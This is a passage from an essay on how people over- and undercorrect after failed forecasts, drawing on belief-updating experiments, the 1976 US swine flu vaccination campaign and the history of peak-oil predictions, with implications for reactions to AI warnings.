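Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, offered an explanation for many of the conflicting results. People usually know which way news should move their beliefs but are unsure how far. They therefore tend towards a moderate reaction, which is too much for weak evidence and too little for strong. Earlier experiments missed the overreaction to weak evidence because they used almost no weak evidence. In all the single-draw studies that Benjamin covered, the draw pointed to the right container at least 60% of the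 time.

Augenblick and colleagues ran the standard experiment with 500 people recruited online. A computer picked one of two decks of cards at random and showed the participant a single card from it. One deck had more diamonds and the other more spades, with splits ranging from almost even to about 95% to 5%. Participants treated the weakest cards as more than twice as informative as they were, and the strongest as about two thirds as informative. They switched from overreacting to underreacting at cards that pointed to the right deck 64% of the time. When a card carried no information, 96% of estimates were exactly 50%, so participants who overreacted to weak cards were not simply avoiding that number.

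Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment with 500 people, in which they changed the starting odds between the decks. For the third, they recruited 500 basketball fans and asked how likely a team was to win after it scored or missed. A basket late in a game is much stronger evidence than an early one. Judged by a calculator based on past games, the fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the proper weight and fourth-quarter events less than two thirds of it.

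Betting and financial markets showed a similar pattern with real money at stake. The betting data covered about 260,000 events in five sports, and the financial data came from options on the S&P 500 share index between 1996 and 2018. In a rational market, price movement should equal, on average, the uncertainty it removes. Prices moved too much early in games and months before options expired. As the information got stronger, the movement increased too little. For each extra unit of uncertainty removed, prices moved by only 0.81 to 0.95 extra units in the five sports and about 0.7 in the options, compared with 1 in a rational market. The market results are less conclusive than the experiments because other biases can also make prices move too much.

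### How large the effect is

Augenblick and colleagues summarised the card experiment with a curve. If $S$ is the true strength of the evidence, measured as the size of the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, people react on average as if it were

$$0.88 \times S^{0.76}$$

In the flood example, residents who followed the curve would overcorrect slightly after one quiet winter if the warner had given a 10% chance of a flood. They would put the probability that the warner's model is right at 46% instead of 48%, and their flood forecast would be 5.2% instead of 5.3%, a difference too small to notice. If the warner had given a 90% chance, the quiet winter would be strong evidence against the model, and residents would underreact to it. They would lower the model's probability only to 17%, when it should fall to 10%, and their flood forecast would be 23% instead of 18%. That error is about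 5 percentage points, compared with 0.1 in the first case.

So the bias in these experiments is far too small to explain why someone would ignore a cautious warner after one false alarm. Something else would have to make the failure feel like strong evidence, possibly how memorable it was or how complex the subject is. Augenblick and colleagues cite work by Spencer Kwon and Johnny Tang, who argue that investors overreact more to kinds of news with a history of extreme outcomes. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) predicts overreaction where the environment is complex and the signals are noisy, as they are in AI forecasting.

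Serious forecasters may also be less biased. In the card experiments, the effect was weaker in people who had more practice at the task and in those who did better on a test of careful thinking. The explanation also assumes that people notice the evidence and know which way it points, but people miss some weak evidence. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, a later theoretical paper, shows that the pattern can fail to hold when people overlook several features of a problem at once.

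The same bias can cause undercorrection or overcorrection, depending on whether people treat a long record as a single strong piece of evidence or a series of weak ones. For example, 23 quiet winters should lower confidence in the 10% warner's model to 10%. Residents who judged the whole record at once, following the curve, would stop at 17%. But if they updated every spring and overreacted slightly each time, the small errors would add up and they would end at about 3%.

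The limited evidence suggests that people undercorrect. Augenblick and colleagues found that people reacted less to several cards than to one card that gave equally strong evidence in total. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, report that people fail to see that two weak signs of a rare event can together be strong evidence for it. But neither study involved people who had watched a prediction fail year after year.

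### How experts explain their failures

Unlike participants in a card experiment, experts have reputations to protect. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how experts behave when their predictions fail. His main project collected some 28,000 predictions from about 280 experts, including economists, political scientists and intelligence analysts. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the experts' average accuracy was only slightly better than random guessing.

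Many experts whose predictions failed did not accept that they had been wrong. Collins's review of Tetlock's book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes two common defences. Experts said that the event had nearly happened, or that they had "made the right mistake" because it was better to be safe than sorry. In earlier work, Tetlock found that experts who relied heavily on such defences tended to keep their confidence after a failure, while those who didn't rely on them lowered it.

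Both defences can be legitimate. A flood that stops an inch below the top of the river bank is more likely under the warner's model than the sceptic's, so she should get credit for it in a fair calculation. But anyone who predicted an event that nearly happened should get the same credit, and Collins notes that almost none of the experts gave it to others.

To defend an overestimate as "better safe than sorry" is to confuse a forecast with a decision. Caution can justify hiring the barriers when the probability is 3%, but it can't justify saying the probability is 30%. Tetlock nevertheless tried adjusting his experts' scores to allow for such reasoning. The experts he called hedgehogs, who explain most events with one big idea, still scored worse than the rest.

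### A single failure and a long record

Together, these findings suggest that people will tend to overcorrect after one striking failure that is weak evidence, and undercorrect after a long run of failures that adds up to strong evidence. To check this, a researcher can divide the change in a forecaster's log odds by the change that the evidence warranted. The ratio should be above 1 in the first case and below 1 in the second. When the warranted change is unknown, statistical tests on series of forecasts can partly substitute for it.

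Such a test has to separate how people react to their own failed predictions from how they react to other people's. Tetlock's experts were defending their own predictions, which gave them a motive to undercorrect, but an audience that heard someone else's false alarm has no such motive. If audiences overcorrect and forecasters undercorrect, the difference may be due to pride rather than the strength of the evidence.

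For AGI, a long record of failure also isn't necessarily strong evidence. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, the 70 years without AGI since 1956 cut the odds of AGI within 20 years by a factor of only about 1.2. With Laplace's starting point, they cut the odds by a factor of about 70. In the card experiment, people overreacted to evidence that changed the odds by less than a factor of about 1.8 and underreacted to stronger evidence. If the same pattern holds for technology forecasts, researchers who once expected AGI within a generation have probably corrected too little, while those who always expected it to take centuries are more likely to have corrected too much.

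## What health authorities did after the 1976 swine flu campaign

In 1976 the US government tried to vaccinate the entire population against a swine flu pandemic. More than 40 million people got the vaccine, but the pandemic never came. This failure might be expected to cause overcorrection, because it was a single memorable false alarm about a danger that most of the experts had privately thought unlikely. Health authorities changed how they made decisions afterwards, but there is little evidence that they became too reluctant to act.

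### From one army camp to the whole country

Joseph Califano, who became US health secretary in 1977, asked the Harvard professors Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg to find out how the government had decided to launch the campaign. Their report, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), reconstructed the decision from official files and interviews with the people involved.

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, began falling ill. A 19-year-old private, David Lewis, left his sickbed to join a march, collapsed and died. *Wagers and Unexpected Outcomes* (Dehner, 2012) describes how New Jersey's chief epidemiologist bet an army doctor that the illness was influenza. The doctor sent samples to the state laboratory to settle the bet, and four contained a flu virus the laboratory couldn't identify. In February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public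 health agency, identified it as swine flu.

Scientists believed a related virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans. Almost nobody under 50 had antibodies to the new virus. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught it from one another, although investigators could confirm only 13 illnesses besides Lewis's death. They searched the rest of New Jersey, other army camps and reports from abroad, but by March they had found no other human cases they couldn't trace to pigs.

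The outbreak also seemed to confirm a theory that the virologist Edwin Kilbourne had described in the New York Times that same week. He warned that flu pandemics came every 11 years, citing 1946, 1957 and 1968. Walter Dowdle, who ran CDC's laboratory at the time, later explained in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2006) that the strain of the 1940s was not different enough from earlier ones for 1946 to count as a pandemic. The recognised pandemics began in 1890, 1918, 1957 and 1968, so only one of the intervals between them was 11 years.

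CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. After no pandemic had appeared, most of them told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance of one between 2% and 20%, though Kilbourne thought it very likely. Hindsight may have lowered these figures. But when a separate group of researchers polled 15 specialists in April and May 1976, the specialists put the chance of further swine flu outbreaks at 10%. According to Dowdle, the specialists also expected any epidemic to be more like those of 1957 and 1968 than the one in 1918.

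Nobody argued about numbers at the March meeting, and the warning became stronger as it moved up the government.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Most of CDC's advisers, privately | 2–20% chance of a pandemic |
| 13 March | David Sencer, director of CDC, in a memo | "Strong possibility" of widespread swine flu |
| 15 March | David Mathews, health secretary, in a note to the budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |
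| 24 March | President Gerald Ford, in public | "Very real possibility" of an epidemic |

Mathews had treated a possible pandemic as certain and assumed that the virus would be as deadly as the one in 1918. Whether a pandemic would happen and how deadly it would be were separate questions. An adviser who thought a pandemic had a 2% chance of happening, and a 2% chance of being that severe if it did, would have put the chance of a pandemic as deadly as 1918's at 1 in 2,500.

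Sencer's memo treated making the vaccine, planning a campaign and injecting 213 million people as a single "go or no go" decision. Only the decision to make the vaccine was urgent, because the manufacturers had to secure fertilised eggs within about two weeks. Russell Alexander, one of the advisers, had asked what evidence would make them stop and store the vaccine instead of using it, but nobody answered him.

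Ford's staff felt they had no choice. One aide called the memo "a gun to our head", since it would have leaked if the president had refused. On 24 March Ford gathered a group of scientists, including the polio vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, and asked for a show of hands, which was unanimous. One scientist later regretted not saying that they should wait until the threat was real. After the vote, Ford announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

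### Correcting the failures of 1957 and 1968

The 1976 campaign was partly a correction for slow responses to the pandemics of 1957 and 1968. In 1957 the US Surgeon General did not recommend vaccination until 28 August, more than three months after the first reports of a possible pandemic, and a black market in vaccine developed. In 1968 the American epidemic was over before scientists had recognised how much the virus had changed. Federal officials had been holding workshops since 1971 on how to deliver vaccine sooner. When the advisers met in 1976, one argued that for the first time they had both the knowledge and the time to vaccinate everybody.

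The 1957 vaccine can't have prevented a million American deaths, the figure Smithsonian Magazine gives. The magazine reports that manufacturers distributed 40 million doses that autumn. Those doses reached about 30 million people, so one in 30 of them would have had to die without the vaccine, but Neustadt and Fineberg put deaths at less than 0.1% of flu cases. The vaccine also did little to stop the spread. Henderson, Courtney and colleagues (2009), in *Public Health and Medical Responses to the 1957-58 Influenza Pandemic*, report an estimate that a quarter of the US population caught the virus.

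The late vaccines were a good reason to start manufacturing early in 1976, but they had no bearing on how likely a pandemic was. The fear of one came more from the 1918 pandemic. Mathews sent colleagues copies of a new book about it and gave one to Ford. The assistant secretary for health, Theodore Cooper, had grown up hearing his father's stories about it. Several advisers also saw a chance to show the public what preventive medicine could do. Officials worried about blame too. One of Sencer's colleagues warned him how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

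Sencer argued against storing the vaccine because vaccination would take too long once an outbreak began. The injection took two weeks to work, and in that time flu could spread through a whole city. CDC estimated that most state programmes would need two to three months to reach everyone. One sceptical state health commissioner told Neustadt and Fineberg that six weeks would have been enough in a real emergency. The campaign's results support Sencer. In mid-November, one of its busiest weeks, it vaccinated 6.4 million people, and vaccinating 200 million at that pace would have taken 31 weeks. More people would have come forward if flu had reached the next town, but clinics would have had to work about five times as fast to finish in six weeks.

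### The campaign and its end

The government had hoped to start vaccinating in July, but in trials, single doses either failed to protect children or gave many of them sore arms and fevers. Insurers then refused to cover the manufacturers, who would not bottle the vaccine without protection from liability. In August, after an unexplained illness among war veterans in Philadelphia briefly revived the fear of swine flu, Congress made the federal government liable for injury claims. The illness turned out to be Legionnaires' disease, which is caused by bacteria.

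The delays gave officials time to reconsider, and by late June they had good reason to. Nobody had found another outbreak anywhere, even in the Southern Hemisphere, where the flu season was approaching its peak. Sabin, who had stood beside Ford at the announcement, now wanted to store the vaccine and train local volunteers to give it quickly if the virus returned. Alexander argued publicly for a similar approach. But most advisers voted to carry on, partly because state officials said their plans had gone too far to change. The first error in responding to the failed warning was therefore undercorrection, since officials kept the plan to vaccinate every adult even though each month without a case made a pandemic less likely.

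Injections began on 1 October. Ten days later, three elderly people with heart disease died in Pittsburgh soon after being vaccinated at the same clinic, and nine states suspended their programmes. CDC then explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans in their early seventies died each day, so some were bound to die shortly after an injection. Neustadt and Fineberg thought that CDC should have published this figure before the campaign started.

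In November, a doctor in Minnesota reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often causes paralysis and is sometimes fatal. Early figures suggested that vaccination made the syndrome about 11 times more likely. The risk to each vaccinated person was still only about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of dying from it about 1 in 2 million. *Lessons Learned from 1976 Swine Influenza Program*, an annex to a later draft of the federal pandemic plan, lists 532 reported cases and 32 deaths by the end of the campaign. Some of those people would have developed the syndrome anyway. With no swine flu to protect people from, the government suspended the campaign on 16 December.

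### The World Health Organization waits

Experts advising the World Health Organization (WHO) met in Geneva on 7 April 1976 and recommended that countries keep watching for the virus. Britain prepared a small stockpile and a programme for people at high risk. Canada's advisers recommended vaccinating about half the population. No other country planned anything close to the American campaign.

Dehner thinks the WHO received too much praise for its caution after the pandemic failed to appear. In his account, American and WHO officials drew on the same evidence, but their differing capacities shaped their views of what should be done. The United States had four active vaccine manufacturers. The WHO could neither make nor distribute vaccine, and few of its member states could have run a crash programme. If the virus had spread, countries that had followed the WHO's advice would probably have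 received vaccine too late, as happened in 1957.

I think Dehner slightly overstates how similar the evidence was. The Geneva meeting took place four weeks after the American advisers met, and the absence of new cases in those weeks was informative. Dowdle writes that by then Fort Dix was "beginning to look like an isolated event".

The countries that waited also provide a clear comparison group, which Y2K lacked. They vaccinated almost no one, and the virus did not spread there either. It had disappeared from Fort Dix more than six months before the first American was vaccinated. So the 1976 warning was a false alarm, and the campaign averted no pandemic.

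### Grading the forecast and the decision

A winter without a pandemic is weak evidence against the forecast of an adviser who gave one a 10% chance. It is much stronger evidence against the forecasts of Mathews, who wrote that the virus "will" kill a million people, and Kilbourne, who thought a pandemic very likely.

The quiet winter after the Fort Dix outbreak also showed that a new flu virus can pass from animals to people, and even cause a large outbreak, without causing a pandemic soon afterwards. Dowdle calls this the major lesson of 1976. Leading experts had assumed that a pandemic always follows when a substantially new strain appears in people, although they had seen this happen only two or three times. The next time such a virus appeared, forecasters should have started from a lower probability than Kilbourne's, but not from zero.

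The decision to vaccinate should be judged separately from the prediction. At the rate observed in 1976, vaccinating 200 million people would have caused about 100 deaths from Guillain-Barré syndrome. The 1957 pandemic killed 116,000 Americans, according to Smithsonian Magazine. If the vaccine could prevent only half that many deaths in a pandemic, the campaign would on average have saved more lives than it took as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 1 in 600. In March, even the most sceptical adviser put the chance well above that.

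However, this calculation only compares vaccinating everybody with doing nothing. The government could also have ordered the vaccine in March and decided later whether to use it. Since no vaccine would be ready before the summer, waiting until then to decide would have had almost no downside, and by then officials would have known that the virus had not spread. The government was right to manufacture the vaccine early, but it should not have promised in March to inject everyone, and that promise would have been a mistake even if a pandemic had followed.

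Sencer defended the campaign 30 years later in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), written with Donald Millar, who had managed the programme at CDC. They argue that when lives are at stake, "it is better to err on the side of ...". They regret that Ford announced the campaign himself, because this made it look political and made it harder to stop. They also accept that the decision to start vaccinating deserves serious debate.

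Their principle can justify buying vaccine, but like the "better safe than sorry" defence used by Tetlock's experts, it cannot justify overstating the odds. It also does not explain why the government kept to its plan after the evidence had changed.

Their article also shows how much memory can differ from the record. Sencer and Millar write that CDC deliberately played down the comparison with 1918 and that a member of Mathews's staff introduced it. But Sencer's own memo, which Neustadt and Fineberg reprinted, mentions the 1918 pandemic and its 450,000 American deaths in its second numbered fact. Sencer and Millar also misremember which of the memo's four options Sencer recommended. Neustadt and Fineberg's account has critics, and Dehner notes that Arthur Silverstein wrote a whole book to rebut it, but the evidence on 1918 comes from the memo itself rather than from their account.

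Fineberg gave his own lessons from the campaign in *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), an interview in the Bulletin of the World Health Organization. He thought the basic mistake was to make every decision at once, with no plan for reviewing them. He also wanted experts to give probabilities, because "possible" can mean 1 in 10 or 1 in a million. And he warned against learning too much from a false alarm. Someone who predicts that your house won't burn down this year will nearly always be right, but cancelling your insurance would still be unwise.

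### American policy after 1976

The government continued to support flu vaccination after the 1976 campaign. In early 1977 Califano, the new health secretary, replaced Sencer as director of the CDC and began making decisions about flu vaccines in meetings open to the press. That February he released vaccine again for people at high risk, after an ordinary strain of flu had broken out in a Miami nursing home. A year later he asked Congress for $15 million to help states buy flu vaccine. Some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed at a programme "from the same folks who brought us swine flu", so health officials had clearly lost some credibility.

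The federal government started a new flu vaccination programme two years after the 1976 campaign. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* (Iskander, Strikas and colleagues, 2013) reports that the government bought 3.4 million doses for the winter of 1978–79 and 2.4 million for the next. It had planned to buy 8 to 9 million, but a shortage of money reduced the purchases and ended the programme after 1980. Officials would have been unlikely to start such a programme if they had been overcorrecting for 1976.

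Health authorities also wrote the first US pandemic plan in 1978. Before 1976, officials had mostly started planning only after a new virus appeared. Iskander and colleagues attribute the change to the swine flu scare and the 1977 return of a mild flu strain that had been absent for 20 years. Most of them worked at CDC, so they may judge its planning generously, but the dates of the plans are documented.

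Dehner sees more lasting damage, writing that the memory of 1976 dampened enthusiasm for intervening against pandemics for nearly two decades. In a 1995 survey that seems to support him, fewer than 60% of state health departments thought they needed their own pandemic plan. But no comparable figure exists from before 1976, when states may have been even less interested. AIDS also emerged in the 1980s, a decade without a flu pandemic, and Dehner himself says that new diseases drew attention and money away from flu. Some officials may well have become more cautious about intervening because of 1976, but there is no evidence that they became more cautious than the false alarm justified.

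The next serious scare, bird flu, was a better test of how officials responded to an uncertain threat. In 1997 the H5N1 virus infected 18 people in Hong Kong and killed six. It returned in 2003 and spread through poultry in Asia. People caught it mainly from sick birds, so, as in 1976, the feared catastrophe might never happen. American officials eventually gave states $550 million to prepare and set out to buy enough antiviral drugs to treat a quarter of the population. They also stockpiled vaccine without starting a vaccination campaign, which is close to what Alexander had proposed in 1976.

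This response was only partly due to lessons from swine flu. The anthrax attacks of 2001 and the SARS outbreak of 2003 had already made the government more willing to spend on preparedness, and H5N1 killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it. But the planners had studied the 1976 campaign. *Lessons Learned from 1976 Swine Influenza Program* recommends "mileposts" at which officials should reconsider a campaign and, if necessary, stop it. It also advises them to calculate in advance how many vaccinated people will die of unrelated causes.

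### The 2009 pandemic and public trust

In April 2009 a new swine flu virus appeared in Mexico and California. By 6 May it had reached 21 other countries, so officials had the evidence of spread that had been missing in 1976. Fineberg said that policymakers had learned the main lesson of the 1976 campaign and could develop a vaccine before deciding who should receive it. He said this early in the pandemic, so it is better evidence of what they intended than of what they later did.

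The pandemic turned out to be mild, and the vaccine came late again. According to *The ‘Influenza’ Vaccine Used during the Samoan Pandemic of 1918*, the virus grew slowly in eggs and the vaccine needed testing, so the American pandemic was largely over before doses were ready. These causes explain the delay more simply than the idea that the memory of 1976 made officials hesitate.

Flahault and Zylberman also describe a weak public response to national vaccination programmes in 2009. Distrust left over from 1976 could explain some of this in the United States but probably not elsewhere, since no other country had run such a campaign. The vaccine also came late and the disease was mild, which would have reduced demand in any country.

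The evidence on trust from 1976 is not much better. A Gallup poll that August found that 93% of Americans had heard of the programme and 53% intended to be vaccinated, though the share intending to be vaccinated fell after the deaths in Pittsburgh. Neustadt and Fineberg guessed that the lasting effect on the general public was small and that the damage was greater among doctors, journalists and politicians, but they admitted that nobody had good information. The number of Americans vaccinated against flu rose from about 10 million in the season before the campaign to nearly 90 million a year by the early 2000s, which is some evidence against lasting public distrust. Wider recommendations and easier access could explain much of that rise, so it doesn't show that trust recovered fully.

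The mild 2009 pandemic is in turn suspected of causing later mistakes. Critics accused the WHO of exaggerating it, which may have made the organisation slow to declare an international emergency over Ebola in West Africa. It did so in August 2014, more than four months after Guinea had reported the outbreak. France had ordered far more swine flu vaccine than it used, which may be why it let its stock of face masks run down before COVID-19 arrived in 2020.

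The order of events fits both suggestions, but neither is an established case of overcorrection, because other causes could have produced the same result. Governments fear that an emergency declaration will harm trade and travel, and masks expire and cost money to replace.

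## What a century of wrong oil forecasts led people to believe

Since at least the 1910s, oil forecasters have repeatedly raised false alarms that supplies would soon run short. Other experts expected American oil to stay plentiful until the end of the twentieth century, but output began a 38-year decline in 1970. These errors in both directions, often decades apart, make oil a good case for studying how people react to repeated failures rather than to a single false alarm like the swine flu campaign.

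### The early scares

In 1950 Leonard Fanning published a history of American oil-shortage scares. Deming (2000), in *Oil*, credits him with seven but lists only six:

- the Model T scare of 1916, when Americans were buying cars in large numbers
- the Gasless Sunday scare of 1918, when the government asked people not to drive on Sundays, to save fuel for the war
- the John Bull scare of 1920–23, a fear that Britain was securing the world's remaining oil
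- the petroleum reserves scare of 1943–44, associated with the interior secretary, Harold Ickes
- the Cold War scare of 1946–47
- the Cold Winter scare of 1947–48

Wars and cold weather can cause real shortages, but these end when the war or the winter does. The forecasts of 1918 and 1947–48 were wrong because people mistook such shortages for the start of permanent ones. In 1916 and the early 1920s, forecasters correctly saw that demand was growing fast but overlooked how much supply could also grow.

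Many such forecasts also relied on a misleading calculation, dividing the country's reserves by its yearly consumption to find out how many years of oil were left. But reserves include only the oil that companies have already found and can extract at a profit with current technology, and companies keep adding to them. Deming reports that from about 1915 to 1995, American reserves always equalled between 10 and 18 years of consumption. Anyone who did this calculation then would have concluded that the oil would be gone within two decades.

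Estimates of the world's total recoverable oil were also too low. In 1920 the US Geological Survey put it at 60 billion barrels. By 1998 the world had produced 800 billion barrels and had another 850 billion in reserve.

Some people in the industry stopped believing such warnings early. In 1918 a trade journalist complained that the "bugaboo of an approaching oil famine" had recurred regularly for 25 years. In 1921 the president of the American Petroleum Institute mocked the "superscientists" who kept measuring the world's oil. Both had a professional interest in optimism, but their doubts proved correct.

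### Hubbert's curve

In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, proposed a better method. He saw that the trouble would start when output began to fall, long before the last barrel, so he tried to forecast the peak. His method had two constraints. Output must start at zero and end at zero, and the area under the production curve must equal all the oil that anyone will ever recover:

$$\int P(t)\,dt = Q_\infty$$

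Here $P(t)$ is output in year $t$ and $Q_\infty$ is the recoverable total. Hubbert drew his 1956 curves by hand to fit the output so far and an assumed total. He later based them on the logistic equation:

$$P = kQ\left(1 - \frac{Q}{Q_\infty}\right)$$

$Q$ is the amount produced so far and $k$ is the early growth rate. At first the bracket is close to 1, so output grows exponentially. As the oil runs out, the bracket shrinks towards zero and output falls. Output peaks when exactly half the total has gone.

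Hubbert's best estimate was that the United States would produce 150 billion barrels of oil in total, with production peaking in about 1965. Raising the total to 200 billion, his upper limit, delayed the peak only to about 1970. The delay was short because only half of the extra 50 billion barrels would come before the peak. At the peak rate he expected, about 3 billion barrels a year, producing those 25 billion barrels would take roughly eight years, though his hand-drawn curves showed a delay of only five.

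The forecast therefore looked safe against moderate errors in the total, but it was much less safe against a second peak. Deming (2023) points out in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* that Hubbert had written in 1941 that a production curve could have "one or more maxima". The 1956 paper even gave the example of Illinois, where oil output had peaked and fallen, then climbed to a second peak about four times as high after companies began exploring with seismographs in 1937. Hubbert assumed that the United States would instead follow Ohio, where output had declined slowly since the 1890s.

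### Hubbert against the Geological Survey

By the 1960s the Geological Survey had become far more optimistic about American oil than it had been in 1920. According to *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy*, a 2014 conference paper, the Survey's estimates reached 590 billion barrels, about three times Hubbert's. Vincent McKelvey, who became the Survey's director in 1971, defended the high figures in a long and increasingly bitter public dispute with Hubbert.

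The earlier false alarms may have encouraged this optimism. A widely used 1981 geology textbook, which Deming quotes, recalled that mineral economists had been afraid to overstate the danger because they "had cried “wolf” too many times in the past". That is some evidence that the scares made experts more reluctant to give warnings. But the textbook was written after the oil crises of the 1970s, in the belief that the danger had finally arrived, and it described what economists said in public. It did not claim that anyone had raised an estimate because of the scares.

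A simpler explanation for the figure of 590 billion barrels is the method used to calculate it, which A. D. Zapp, a geologist at the Survey, had proposed in the early 1960s. American companies had drilled about 1.1 billion feet of exploratory wells and found about 130 billion barrels. Zapp thought that exploring the country thoroughly would take 5 billion feet. If further drilling found as much oil per foot, the total would be 130 × 5/1.1, or about 590 billion barrels. Hubbert objected that companies drill the most promising places first, and showed that the oil found per foot had already fallen steeply.

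Zapp's calculation doesn't depend on the scares, so his method probably accounts for the number, though the scares may have made it easier to believe. McKelvey had argued in 1959 that human ingenuity could increase resources "to an unpredictable extent", and a long run of estimates that proved too low was a fair reason to think so. His mistake was to defend a specific high number when this argument supported a wide range.

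At a United Nations conference in 1949, Hubbert conceded that past estimates of the world's oil had usually been too low, "and often grossly so". He thought newer estimates deserved more trust because they drew on a detailed inventory of the world's sedimentary rocks. But an inventory of rocks can't show which ones future engineers will be able to extract oil from, so Hubbert's estimates had the same weakness as the old ones.

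### The swing back to scarcity

American oil output peaked in 1970 at about 3.5 billion barrels. Hubbert's best estimate was five years too early, and output in 1970 was 13% above even his upper curve. But the peak year fell within his range, and he became famous for predicting it.

Then, in October 1973, Arab countries stopped exporting oil to the United States because of its support for Israel, and prices quadrupled. The embargo hurt more because American imports had nearly doubled to 6.2 million barrels a day. Many Americans took the queues at petrol stations as further proof that Hubbert was right, although the embargo was a political decision and was no evidence of how much oil was left in the ground.

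In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter told Americans that oil and gas were "simply running out" and that world output could probably rise for only another six or eight years. His administration forced McKelvey to resign. According to the 2014 conference paper, officials also used Hubbert's forecasts to justify refusing subsidies for oil exploration, since paying companies to look for oil seemed pointless if there was none to find.

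Hubbert's success was a good reason to trust his forecasts more. Suppose his model gave an 80% chance of a peak between 1965 and 1970, while a rival model gave every year in the next 50 an equal chance. The rival gave those six years a 12% chance, so the peak favoured Hubbert's model by a factor of nearly seven. But in the same 1956 paper he also forecast natural gas output, and by 1998 the country was producing more than twice as much as he had predicted.

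Many of Hubbert's admirers ignored such errors. In 1990 the National Academy of Sciences called his model a "mathematical proof". The geologist Peter McCabe, whom Deming cites, objected that an accurate prediction doesn't show that the method behind it is correct. McCabe's example was Pennsylvania anthracite, a type of coal whose output closely followed a Hubbert curve as it rose and fell. Output fell because people stopped buying the coal, and plenty of it remains.

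Treating the model as proven was an overcorrection. Hopes for abundant American oil had failed, at least for the time being, which justified more concern about domestic supply. But that failure was much weaker evidence about the rest of the world, where geologists had explored less and the amount of recoverable oil was even harder to estimate.

### Forecasts of a world peak

Hubbert also applied the method to world oil output. Assuming a total of 2,000 billion barrels, he expected output to peak in about 1995 at 40 billion barrels a year. As that date passed, others predicted later peaks.

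| Forecaster | Forecast for world output |
|---|---|
| Hubbert | Peak in about 1995 |
| Carter (1977) | Growth for another six or eight years, to about 1985 |
| Craig Bond Hatfield (1997) | Permanent decline "virtually certain" to begin within 20 years |
| Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère (1998) | Peak shortly after 2000 |
| Kenneth Deffeyes | Peak on 24 November 2005 |

Campbell and Laherrère, two petroleum geologists, revived the subject in Scientific American. They put past production at 800 billion barrels and remaining reserves at 850 billion. If there was little left to discover, the world had already used almost half its oil, so under Hubbert's method the peak was close. Some of their allies went much further. The geologist L. F. Ivanhoe predicted an "economic implosion" that would leave many rich countries looking like the Russia of the 1990s.

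All of these dates were wrong. In IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking*, the energy researcher Vaclav Smil found that world crude output had set a new record nearly every year since 2005, apart from dips in 2007 and 2009. By 2018 it was almost 14% higher than in the year Deffeyes had given for the peak.

The forecasters had underestimated the total amount of oil, but Hubbert had also overestimated how fast people would use it. World output was 34 billion barrels in 2018, below the 40 billion he had expected for 1995. Slower use delays the peak even if the total never changes. Hubbert's curve has no term for price, so it could not account for people burning less oil when it became expensive.

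### How shale broke the curve

American output kept falling until 2008, when it reached 1.8 billion barrels, about half the 1970 level. Companies then combined two techniques to extract oil from shale, a rock too dense for oil to flow through by itself. They drilled down to the shale and turned the well sideways to run along the layer. They then used hydraulic fracturing, pumping in fluid at high pressure to crack the rock and let the oil out.

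In 2018 the United States produced 4.0 billion barrels of oil and passed its 1970 record. Like Illinois before it, the country had reached a new high after a long decline. Its output in 2019 was more than 13 times what Hubbert's main curve implied for that year, and more than six times what his upper curve implied. Ohio, the state Hubbert had used as a model of decline, also passed its record from the 1890s.

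Deming treats 2019 as the new peak, but output has since passed that level too. Blum (2026), in *As attention spans move on from Iran and oil*, puts current American production at a record of more than 14 million barrels a day, or about 5.1 billion a year.

By the end of 2021 the United States had produced a total of 239 billion barrels, well above Hubbert's upper limit of 200 billion. In 1956 the Department of the Interior had considered 300 billion a reasonable total. At the current rate, the country would reach that in about 2033 and the Survey's 590 billion in about 2090. The optimists were right that Hubbert's total was too low, but the extra oil came largely from a kind of rock that Zapp could not have learned about from his drilling records.

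### A failed method and a failed conclusion

The soundness of a forecasting method should be judged separately from the truth of its conclusion. Hubbert's 1956 method was unsound, yet it gave a nearly correct date for a peak in United States oil production that was not exceeded for almost half a century. People who judged the method by that date trusted it too much, and people who judge every claim about oil depletion by the method's later failures can trust those claims too little.

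The failures refuted the assumptions that geologists can determine in advance how much oil is recoverable and that prices and technology have little effect on output. Hubbert's method can't produce a reliable date for the peak without both assumptions. Each extra 1,000 billion barrels in the world total means another 500 billion are produced before the peak, which delays it by about 15 years at the 2018 production rate. Deming cites a world estimate of 10,000 billion barrels, which would put the halfway point about a century away.

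The failed forecasts did not show that output never peaks. Individual oil fields run down, and American output fell for 38 years. A country that had planned in 1970 for rising domestic output would have been badly wrong for a generation. World output will also peak one day because oil is finite, though falling demand may be the cause. Deming, who is openly hostile to Hubbert, expects such a peak as nuclear power gradually replaces oil.

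In *Peak Oil, 20 Years Later*, Bardi (2018) defends the peak oil movement, to which he belonged. He admits that it missed the date and misjudged unconventional sources such as shale, but argues that there was never a compelling reason to dismiss the idea. He is right about the general idea of depletion, but the movement's distinctive claim was that the peak was close, and its errors gave people good reason to reject that claim. Hatfield had called a decline by 2017 "virtually certain", so the failure of his forecast in particular warranted a large correction.

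Bardi also complains that anyone who mentions peak oil now gets called a catastrophist. If he's right, some people have gone from believing in an early peak to refusing to discuss any peak, but his complaint doesn't show how many. A flawed method in geology can't by itself refute a conclusion about AI, so citing peak oil isn't enough to dismiss AI warnings.

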